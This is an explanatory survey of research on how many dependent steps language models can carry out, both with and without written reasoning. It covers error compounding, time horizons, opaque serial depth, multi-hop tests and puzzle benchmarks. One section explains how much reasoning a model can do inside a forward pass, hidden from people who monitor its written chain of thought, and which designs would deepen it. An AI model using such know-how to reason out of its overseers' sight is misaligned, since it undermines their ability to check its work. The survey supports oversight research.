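Voting took the place of a separate check. For every move, the system sampled answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and a single wrong answer takes the rest, the right answer wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability

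1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

The run needed at least three samples per move, or more than three million in all. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini because they expected it to cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models they had compared. By their formulas, splitting the task so finely was essential, because at the same accuracy, asking for 10,000 moves per call would have cost more than 10,000 times as much. Whole sequences would rarely have matched well enough to win votes.

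The system finished without an error, but the errors in its individual votes were not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong, but in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors, since a model that rambles has usually become confused. One move still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper prints for it, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top of the stack, and put disk 13 on it. A trial of 10,000 moves is too small to reveal a problem this rare, yet one wrong move is enough to make the whole chain fail.

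The experimenters decided in advance what counted as a step and wrote the strategy into every prompt: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Models often suggest this strategy when they aren't given one, but here they didn't have to find it or decide whether to trust it. The experiment therefore tests execution (carrying out known steps) but not planning, which Harth considers the hard part.

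Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory ran the experiment, describes the moves as "dependent steps". They were dependent in this set-up because each call started from the position that the previous one had reported. The puzzle itself needs far fewer sequential steps, since one can calculate any move directly from its number. Completing a million steps this way is therefore weak evidence of how deep a problem the system could solve.

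Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the models split the task themselves. In some calls, the models proposed ways to divide a multiplication into simpler parts, and in others they voted on the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. This answers part of Harth's objection to scaffolding, because the models worked out the split, but multiplication is a familiar task with a well-known way of dividing it up.

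### A half-life for AI agents

Most real tasks don't come with a list of steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures their length in time instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and related fields, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. This is the pⁿ law with minutes in place of steps, and dividing the task into larger or smaller pieces doesn't change the result.

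An agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the half-life. METR had estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For 99% success, the length should be about 1/70 of the half-life.

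Ord judged the fit by plotting his curves over METR's, without a formal statistical test. His curves looked about as good overall, although they used one adjustable number per agent and METR's used two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The human data fitted less well. People succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so with a constant failure rate their success rate would have been 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. People may have been better than agents at repairing errors, though a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

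In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve whose extra parameter, k, is below 1 if the failure rate falls over time, 1 if it stays constant, and above 1 if it rises. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, with values around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

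The difference is large at success rates well above or below 50%. If k = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant rate. But its 99% horizon is only 3 seconds, compared with 52 under a constant rate. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long as the Weibull does. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires such reliability.

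Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but half the tasks are hard, with a 20% chance of getting through each hour, and half are easy, with an 80% chance. The agent succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks. At two hours, it succeeds at 4% of the hard tasks and 64% of the easy ones, or 34% overall, whereas a single constant rate for all tasks would give 25%. The failure rate seems to fall only because the longer tasks the agent completes are mostly easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

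Running the same task more than once can separate the two explanations. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is also 34%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao proves that the two chances are equal whenever failure rates stay constant during a task, provided runs are independent and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If the failure rate falls during a task, a single task with the same chance of success as two runs is more than twice as long as the repeated task, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long.

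Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the leading models, the matching task was typically only about 1.3 times as long in the older release and 1.4 times in the newer one, which points to a rising rate. In the older release, this held for all five leading models even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. The newer release gives weaker support, because the result was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times.

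A rising rate could mean that errors lead to further errors. It could also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI, so that a task which takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for a model. METR's data isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because each task appears at only one length. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several points, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors in some runs to see whether the model recovers.

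## How deep models reason without writing anything down

A model can also take several dependent steps inside one forward pass, before writing anything. Developers want to know how many because they monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which doesn't show these hidden steps. The number also affects how to interpret any count of written steps, since one written line may contain several hidden ones.

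A forward pass does a lot of computation but in few sequential steps. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier positions in the text to each position, and a feed-forward part, which then processes the information at each position. Each layer processes all positions in a prompt at the same time, so a longer prompt adds computation but no layers.

### What a single pass can compute

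Theorems about transformers place a formal limit on how much sequential reasoning they can do without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* draws on work by Hahn, Merrill and others showing that a shallow circuit of logic gates can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Depending on the assumptions, the circuit's depth either stays constant as the input grows or rises with the logarithm of the input's length. The assumptions include a limit on numerical precision, because a number with unlimited digits could store unlimited information.

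Most experts believe that P-complete problems have no highly parallel solution. If they are right, no transformer can solve these problems at every input size by answering immediately. One P-complete problem is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices with uncertain outcomes.

A chain of thought removes the limit if the model can write enough tokens. To evaluate a logic circuit, for example, the model can write the output of one gate per token. Each pass only has to find two earlier values and combine them, which takes a few layers. A circuit with 1,000 gates therefore takes about 1,000 tokens. The same method works for any computation that can be written as a circuit, so a transformer with suitable weights can solve every problem in P if the chain's length can grow as a fixed power of the input's length and the model can keep track of positions in such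 a long text.

The limit on immediate answers holds for any weights. The result about written chains only guarantees that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Both results concern inputs that grow indefinitely, so neither gives the number of steps a 60-layer model can take on a short question.

### Opaque serial depth in numbers

Opaque serial depth can be calculated for an actual network. It is the length of the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through any point people can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, the tokens are the interpretable points, so no such path can run through more than one forward pass, however long the answer is. The longest path leads to the last token, whose forward pass covers the most text.

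*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* gives upper bounds on the serial depth of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They range from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The length of the text barely affects these bounds. Doubling it adds only 20 operations in the largest model, because summing twice as many numbers in pairs takes one more round.

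Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a variant of the measure in 2026. It permits more powerful basic operations, namely any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17),

where the hidden size is how many numbers represent each token, the context length is how many tokens the model can take in, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

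Most of this formula comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer contains three sums over the hidden size and one over the feed-forward part, which is usually four times as wide and so takes two extra rounds. Together these four sums take 4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + 2 rounds. Attention adds one sum over about 128 numbers, which takes 7 rounds, and one over the whole context. Everything else in the layer takes about 8 rounds, so the 17 in the formula is 2 + 7 + 8.

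A model might have 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the hidden size and context length are 13 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. In each layer, 78 of the 86 rounds add up lists.

The figure of 5,160 is therefore an upper bound on the number of consecutive elementary operations, not a count of reasoning steps. Doubling the hidden size would raise it by 240 without adding any layers. The choice of permitted operations affects the result even more. Redwood Research calculates a depth of 1,954 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, less than half the earlier figure of 4,490 for the same network.

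The number of layers is probably a better guide to how many reasoning steps a model can do in a row. If looking up a fact takes at least one layer, a 60-layer model can do at most 60 look-ups in a row, and if it takes five layers, the limit is 12.

### How design changes the depth

The depth of open models has grown slowly. According to Redwood Research, it has risen with roughly the fourth root of their active parameters, the ones they use for each token. Training is most efficient when active parameters grow with the square root of training computation, so depth should grow with its eighth root. Training computation has historically grown fivefold each year. At that rate, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and doubles every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and Redwood Research would be surprised if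 any closed one had more than twice that.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of two recent Chinese models with unusually high depth for their number of layers. It runs a repetitive rescaling procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. This is more than the rest of the model contributes. Yet the procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can hardly be doing any reasoning. Redwood Research treats this case as a flaw in its definition of depth.

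Some of Kimi-K3's layers carry a hidden state from each token to the next. This adds a moderate amount of sequential depth, because the result, like a running total, can be computed in far fewer rounds than the token-by-token process suggests. Redwood Research still considers the design somewhat concerning for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning.

Other designs would raise the limit much further. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before it produces a token, so 60 layers run twice are as deep as 120 layers run once. A latent-reasoning model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer instead of converting it to a word. If the 60-layer model above ran 1,000 passes in a row this way, its depth would be 5.16 million.

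Some similar-sounding changes add no depth. Researchers have trained models to fold several written steps into one forward pass, which fits more reasoning into the same layers. Training can also make a chain of thought hard to read, but Redwood Research still counts such a chain as text because the model began by imitating human writing and the tokens still belong to its vocabulary. People may therefore be unable to follow a model's reasoning even when its opaque depth is low.

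Outsiders can't calculate the depth of a closed model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's best earlier models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

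### Questions that join several facts

Researchers test how many steps models take within a pass by asking questions that join several facts and require an immediate answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to link Johansson to 1984, and 1984 to the United States. Each link is a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

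A right answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops. The model may have guessed the United States, which has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. Or it may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often in training that it associates one with the other. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

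Because of shortcuts like these, the number of hops in a question is only an upper limit on the number the model makes. If a model has stored a direct link from the first item to the third in a four-item chain, it needs only two hops to answer a three-hop question.

Testing models on invented facts can rule out the possibility that they memorized the combined answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained several models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, on made-up facts and then asked questions that required joining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. For instance, researchers might teach a model that a fictional person was born in Lyon and then ask for that person's country of birth. No training text links the person to France, so a model that reliably answers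 such questions without writing anything down must have joined the two facts internally.

The models couldn't combine two invented facts even though they had trained on both. The order of the layers may explain this. A model has to finish the first hop before it can look up the fact it needs for the second. If that fact is available only in early layers, the model finishes the first hop too late to look it up. A familiar fact may be available in more layers than one learned in a brief round of extra training, which would explain why real facts helped. If so, looped models would also have an advantage beyond their extra depth, because their early layers run again.

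Errors in recalling facts can also make a model's depth look too low. A model that recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time and joins facts perfectly will still fail about 27% of three-hop questions. A fair test of depth therefore has to test recall of the individual facts as well.

More recent models do far better on some tests of this kind. On 1,000 questions that required following a chain of look-ups, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra answered all of them correctly, including chains of ten hops. But ten hops may need fewer than ten dependent operations. If the links are all in the prompt, a model could join neighbouring links into longer ones, as in the table example, and four rounds of this would cover up to 16 hops. The perfect score shows that Astra's limit on this test is beyond ten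 hops, but not how far beyond, because the longest chains in the test have ten hops.

### Hidden reasoning measured in human time

Most questions don't divide neatly into hops, so *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, measures difficulty by the time a person needs to answer. It extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt to 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other fields. Prompts and output restrictions kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

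GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, meaning it could immediately answer about half the questions that take a person three minutes with pencil, paper and a calculator. Horizons had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

The human times are a weak point. Some benchmarks came with measured times, the researchers ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, estimated the rest. The trend stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured times. The three-minute figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from under one minute to about an hour.

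The researchers also measured difficulty by how much another model had to write. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, tried each question eight times, and they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this token figure had doubled every 437 days. The two measures give fairly similar growth rates, even though only the first depends on people.

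Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in their benchmarks test factual recall, and that a model may remember something a person would spend minutes working out. They still think the headline number mostly reflects reasoning, because many of the questions require a lot of it.

Ward and colleagues compare their result with a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4, which they attribute to most later gains coming from written reasoning. This fits the theory, since a longer chain of thought adds sequential depth, unlike a more capable forward pass.

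Their trend pointed to a hidden horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra seems to have passed 7 minutes in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. It also mentions a 30-minute estimate, for mathematics only, by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The test suite is no longer hard enough to give a precise figure. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so its success rate falls too slowly with task length to show clearly where it reaches 50%. The usual calculation, using only the benchmarks with short answers, puts that point at 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this implausible, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

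When a reader asked what evidence supported that assumption, the reply cited Astra's low scores on some fairly short puzzles and acknowledged that the method was "not super principled". Changing the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks gave central estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores barely varied gave about 9 minutes, though this probably understates Astra's ability because it excludes the tests Astra did best on.

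The raw scores need no such assumption, and they show a large but uneven improvement:

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of the same kind) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

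The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Astra received a new prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, which helped draw out its ability. But the prompt alone seems unlikely to explain a jump from 1% to 55%. The low scores on Sudoku and KenKen fit the idea that hidden reasoning still has limited depth, since solvers of these puzzles often can't fill in a square until they have worked out others. Astra's 50% horizon on KenKen alone was about 15 seconds.

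Its hidden reasoning is also unreliable. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the 80% horizon was only 1.5 minutes, or about a twelfth of the 50% horizon. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would have been about a third of the 50% horizon.

### Why the bound and the behaviour differ

A forward pass can contain thousands of operations in a row, yet models have often struggled to combine two facts. One reason is that most of those operations are rounds of addition, and even a simple look-up uses many of them. The other is that the bound describes the longest computation that could fit into the network, while a model's behaviour depends on whether training has put the right operations in the right layers.

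Models therefore have a lot of room to improve without getting deeper. At the rates above, the hidden time horizon would grow nearly eightfold in three years, while open models would become only about 1.8 times as deep. The comparison is rough because the depth trend comes from open models and the leading horizons come from closed ones. Still, Pachocki's statement also implies that OpenAI's models haven't become much deeper since GPT-4, so most of the growth in hidden reasoning must have come from better use of existing depth, more parallel work, or memory.

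An experiment with filler tokens shows that parallel work contributes. The researchers who tested Astra added counting numbers (1, 2, 3...) to the end of each prompt. Because the researchers chose these tokens in advance, the tokens can't carry results from one forward pass to the next. They give the model more positions at which to compute, but no more layers. With 500 of them, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%. The effect varied between tests, and on one about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

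A hidden horizon of three or thirty minutes can't be converted into a number of dependent steps. Human time and o3-mini's tokens both measure something closer to total work than to depth, and a forward pass can handle independent parts of a problem in parallel. A person may need several minutes for twenty separate small calculations that a model does at the same time in a few layers. The same model may be unable to complete a short chain of deductions that takes the person only seconds.

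Hidden reasoning also changes how much reasoning a written step represents. If one model writes a line for every hop and another writes a line for every three, ten lines represent 10 hops from the first model and 30 from the second. The same number of lines can therefore represent more reasoning as models improve, even if the lines look much the same.

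## How many steps models carry out when they write their reasoning down

When a model writes its reasoning down, the number of steps it can carry out is no longer limited by its number of layers, but usually by its mistakes. Researchers measure how many steps it completes before making one, using tasks whose length they can set and whose intermediate results they can check. Many of these tasks test only execution, because the prompt already contains the plan. Models tend to complete far fewer steps on tasks that also require planning.

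### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the experimenters name one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers, adds them to its running total and reports the new total. Each look-up and the addition that follows it count as one step.

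The experimenters scored the answers in two ways. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the change from one total to the next is right, even if the earlier total was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to that step. If the correct totals are 10, 25 and 20, and a model reports 10, 26 and 21, its third step counts as correct for step accuracy because it correctly subtracted 5. The run still fails on task accuracy because the second total was wrong.

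The first test used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. The models got one word per turn and had to report the new total without writing anything else. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. This means its accuracy over those turns averaged at most about 95.5% per step, so it must have fallen after the first step.

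Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they did only one part of the step, either looking up numbers or adding two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. They seem to have difficulty keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

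Step accuracy fell as the runs went on. This might have been because the text was getting longer, or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. If only length mattered, the share of wrong answers would not affect accuracy.

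Even with no wrong answers in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Three much larger models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but they also got worse after a faulty one. Greater size therefore largely solved the length problem, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Self-conditioning may occur because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

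Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. They also note that the set-up removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn independently.

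Ordinary models also did better when they were shown only the last few turns, which is some evidence that a fresh start matters. Leaving out the earlier turns works here because the latest total contains all the past information needed for the next step, as the current position of the disks did in the million-step Tower of Hanoi experiment, but it wouldn't work for a proof whose last line depends on its first.

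When told to recheck their totals, Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra writing filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Self-conditioning matters most in long projects, where a few mistakes are inevitable and the agent has to keep working after them. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. One agent, for example, kept rephrasing a search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because people can often disagree about whether an agent's step was a mistake.

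### Thousands of steps in one reply

In another test, the experimenters put all the words into a single turn and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below assumes a constant and independent error rate.

| Model, with written reasoning | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
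| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

Large models that had to answer directly couldn't manage more than about six steps. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four, while R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, managed over 100. R1 was already available when Harth put DeepSeek at 4 on his scale. His figure is compatible with R1's result because he had in mind steps that a model has to find for itself, but the gap shows how much the count depends on what is treated as a step.

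The experimenters ran only 20 to 50 trials for each frontier model to save money, so the exact lengths are uncertain. The fivefold gap between GPT-5 and the next-best model is probably too large to be due to chance.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory do the single-turn task in parallel. Adding 2,176 numbers in pairs takes only 12 rounds, and a transformer could in principle learn to add the whole list in a fixed number of layers. The 2,176 steps therefore measure the amount of work, and the task may require very little sequential depth. The models that answered directly had clearly not learned the shortcut. A reasoning model might still use part of it, for instance by adding several numbers at once before writing down a subtotal.

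They argue that the version with many turns is safe from this objection because the words arrive one at a time. This is only partly true, since a model could ignore its last total and add up all the words so far. They also tried a task that is harder to do in parallel, multiplying a chain of two-by-two grids of numbers (matrices). Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two matrices, and written reasoning again helped a great deal. But a model could also multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, so the minimum number of rounds still grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

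Even within one task, the number of steps a model carries out depends on how the experimenters present them. When they kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many went into each turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized turns.

### Chains of harder steps

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares three tasks, each with a different kind of step. In the first, the model rotates, shifts and swaps the numbers in a three-by-three grid. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, ten agents form alliances and rivalries. Each step adds one relationship, and the model has to work out what that implies for the other agents.

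They ran 6,000 trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, with 40 trials for each combination of model, task and length. The models wrote out their work step by step. The experimenters set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results varied enormously between tasks:

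| Task | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven variables | 98% | 90% | 55% |
| Number grid | 58% | 25% | 10% |
| Alliances | 35% | 5% | 5% |

Chapra and colleagues fitted the pⁿ formula to the results. The three strongest models got 92% to 93% of steps right on the grid and 95% to 99% on the variables. On alliances, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best-fit accuracy was 86.3% per step, which gives a 50% horizon of 4.7 steps. Every other model did worse on alliances.

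The horizon of 4.7 steps for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably too high. The fitted curve predicts 48% success at five steps, the shortest length tested, but the model's actual success rate was only 35%. That result on its own would imply a horizon of 3.3 steps. A few correct answers on much longer chains raised the fitted value, and some of those were probably lucky.

The written traces support this suspicion. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers came after the model's written reasoning had already gone wrong. On the alliances task, the share was 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 14 of its 25 correct answers. The experimenters checked 20 such traces from that task and found none in which the model had taken a different but valid route. Scoring only final answers can therefore overstate how many steps a model has completed.

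Chapra and colleagues think the alliance task may expose a limit of the transformer architecture, because all the models went wrong after only three or four steps. But they tested no reasoning models, which they call the main limitation of their study. The prompt also mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on 15-step chains stayed at zero when it was told to restate every belief after each operation, but rose to 20% when each agent was given a labelled slot. That is only four of 20 runs, but it would be surprising if better labels could overcome a limit of the architecture.

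A larger study, *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026), included reasoning models. It gave 15 models two starting numbers and a written list of operations, such as adding the second result to the first or dividing the fourth by the second. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. The temperature was again zero, and the models could write up to 32,768 tokens, with a higher limit if they ran out. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model each lost more than 55 percentage points.

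These averages don't fit a single error rate. An accuracy of 63% at 5 steps implies that models get 91% of steps right, but at that rate they would almost never complete 95 steps correctly. The 20% accuracy at 95 steps implies that they get 98% of steps right. Averaging over strong and weak models would produce this pattern, as would failures that have little to do with the number of steps. Panda and colleagues found that models often gave no answer, answered too soon, or wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained.

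They also varied how far back each operation could look for its inputs. When operations could use results from up to seven steps earlier, average accuracy was about 24 points lower than when they used only the most recent ones. Greater depth is unlikely to explain the drop, because the longest chain of dependent steps tends to get shorter when an operation can skip the latest result. Finding the right earlier result in the text seems to be a separate difficulty.

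### Finding a way through a maze

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) requires models to work out the steps themselves. The prompt describes a maze in ordinary sentences, and the model has to list the actions that lead to the goal, including picking up keys and unlocking doors. Experimenters can separately vary the number of actions required, the number of locked doors that force a detour, and the share of irrelevant facts.

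In the main test, each maze had 40 by 40 cells and two keys. The experimenters ran each problem five times at temperature 1. Success fell roughly exponentially with the length of the route. They summarised each model by the route length at which its success falls to about 37%, which was 85.7 actions for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B. The corresponding 50% horizons are about 59 actions and one action. They report that GPT-5, released as they were finishing the paper, showed the same kind of decline.

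Irrelevant facts greatly reduced success. On routes of 40 to 60 actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more than 70% of the time without them and about 20% of the time when there were as many of them as useful facts. By the pⁿ formula, this drop cuts the horizon to less than a quarter of what it was, even though the routes did not get longer. Extra locked doors also lowered success, but shuffling the facts made little difference.

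The mistakes were often omissions. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rarely invented rooms or facts but left out actions that the route required. On a task like this, the number of actions in the solution is a poor guide to what makes it difficult, because a model may correctly list fifty moves along a corridor but omit picking up the key needed to make them.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

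The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on long problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, DeepSeek's R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

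"The Illusion of Thinking" tests models on four puzzles that can be enlarged step by step. One is the Tower of Hanoi, another involves swapping rows of checkers, and a third involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In the fourth, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

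On every puzzle, accuracy declined as the puzzle got larger, then dropped to nearly zero. Reasoning models could solve larger puzzles than their ordinary counterparts, but had no advantage on the smallest ones. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, even though they had most of their token allowance left. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves respectively.

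This collapse is partly due to the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each extra disk. At a constant error rate of 0.3% per move, a model would solve 91% of five-disk puzzles, 46% of eight-disk puzzles and 5% of ten-disk puzzles. But the error rate doesn't seem to have been constant. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that made errors that often would fail more than half of all five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. With 12 disks it made an error within 50 moves, although with ten it made more than 100 correct moves before its first error.

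In one of several replies to the paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiments had mostly measured limits on output. Claude Opus did most of the writing. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token reply can fit the moves for 12 or perhaps 13 disks, and the output limit therefore can't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen acknowledged this gap and suggested that models cut their answers short well before the limit, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

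Shojaee and colleagues answered this in a revised version of their paper. A model that only stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list of moves, whereas these lists contained wrong moves within the first 10% or 15% of the solution. The evidence supports their answer, at least for Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight to ten disks. The revised version also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

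Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Their revised paper leaves those cases out. They say their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. No single reply had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse: they had trouble from four disks onward and often moved disks back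 and forth without making progress.

On the solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. With room for four, one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats the same two crossings and nobody is ever separated from their own agent. A boat that holds three forces the solver to split pairs up and plan ahead to avoid forbidden combinations.

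### Planning and execution

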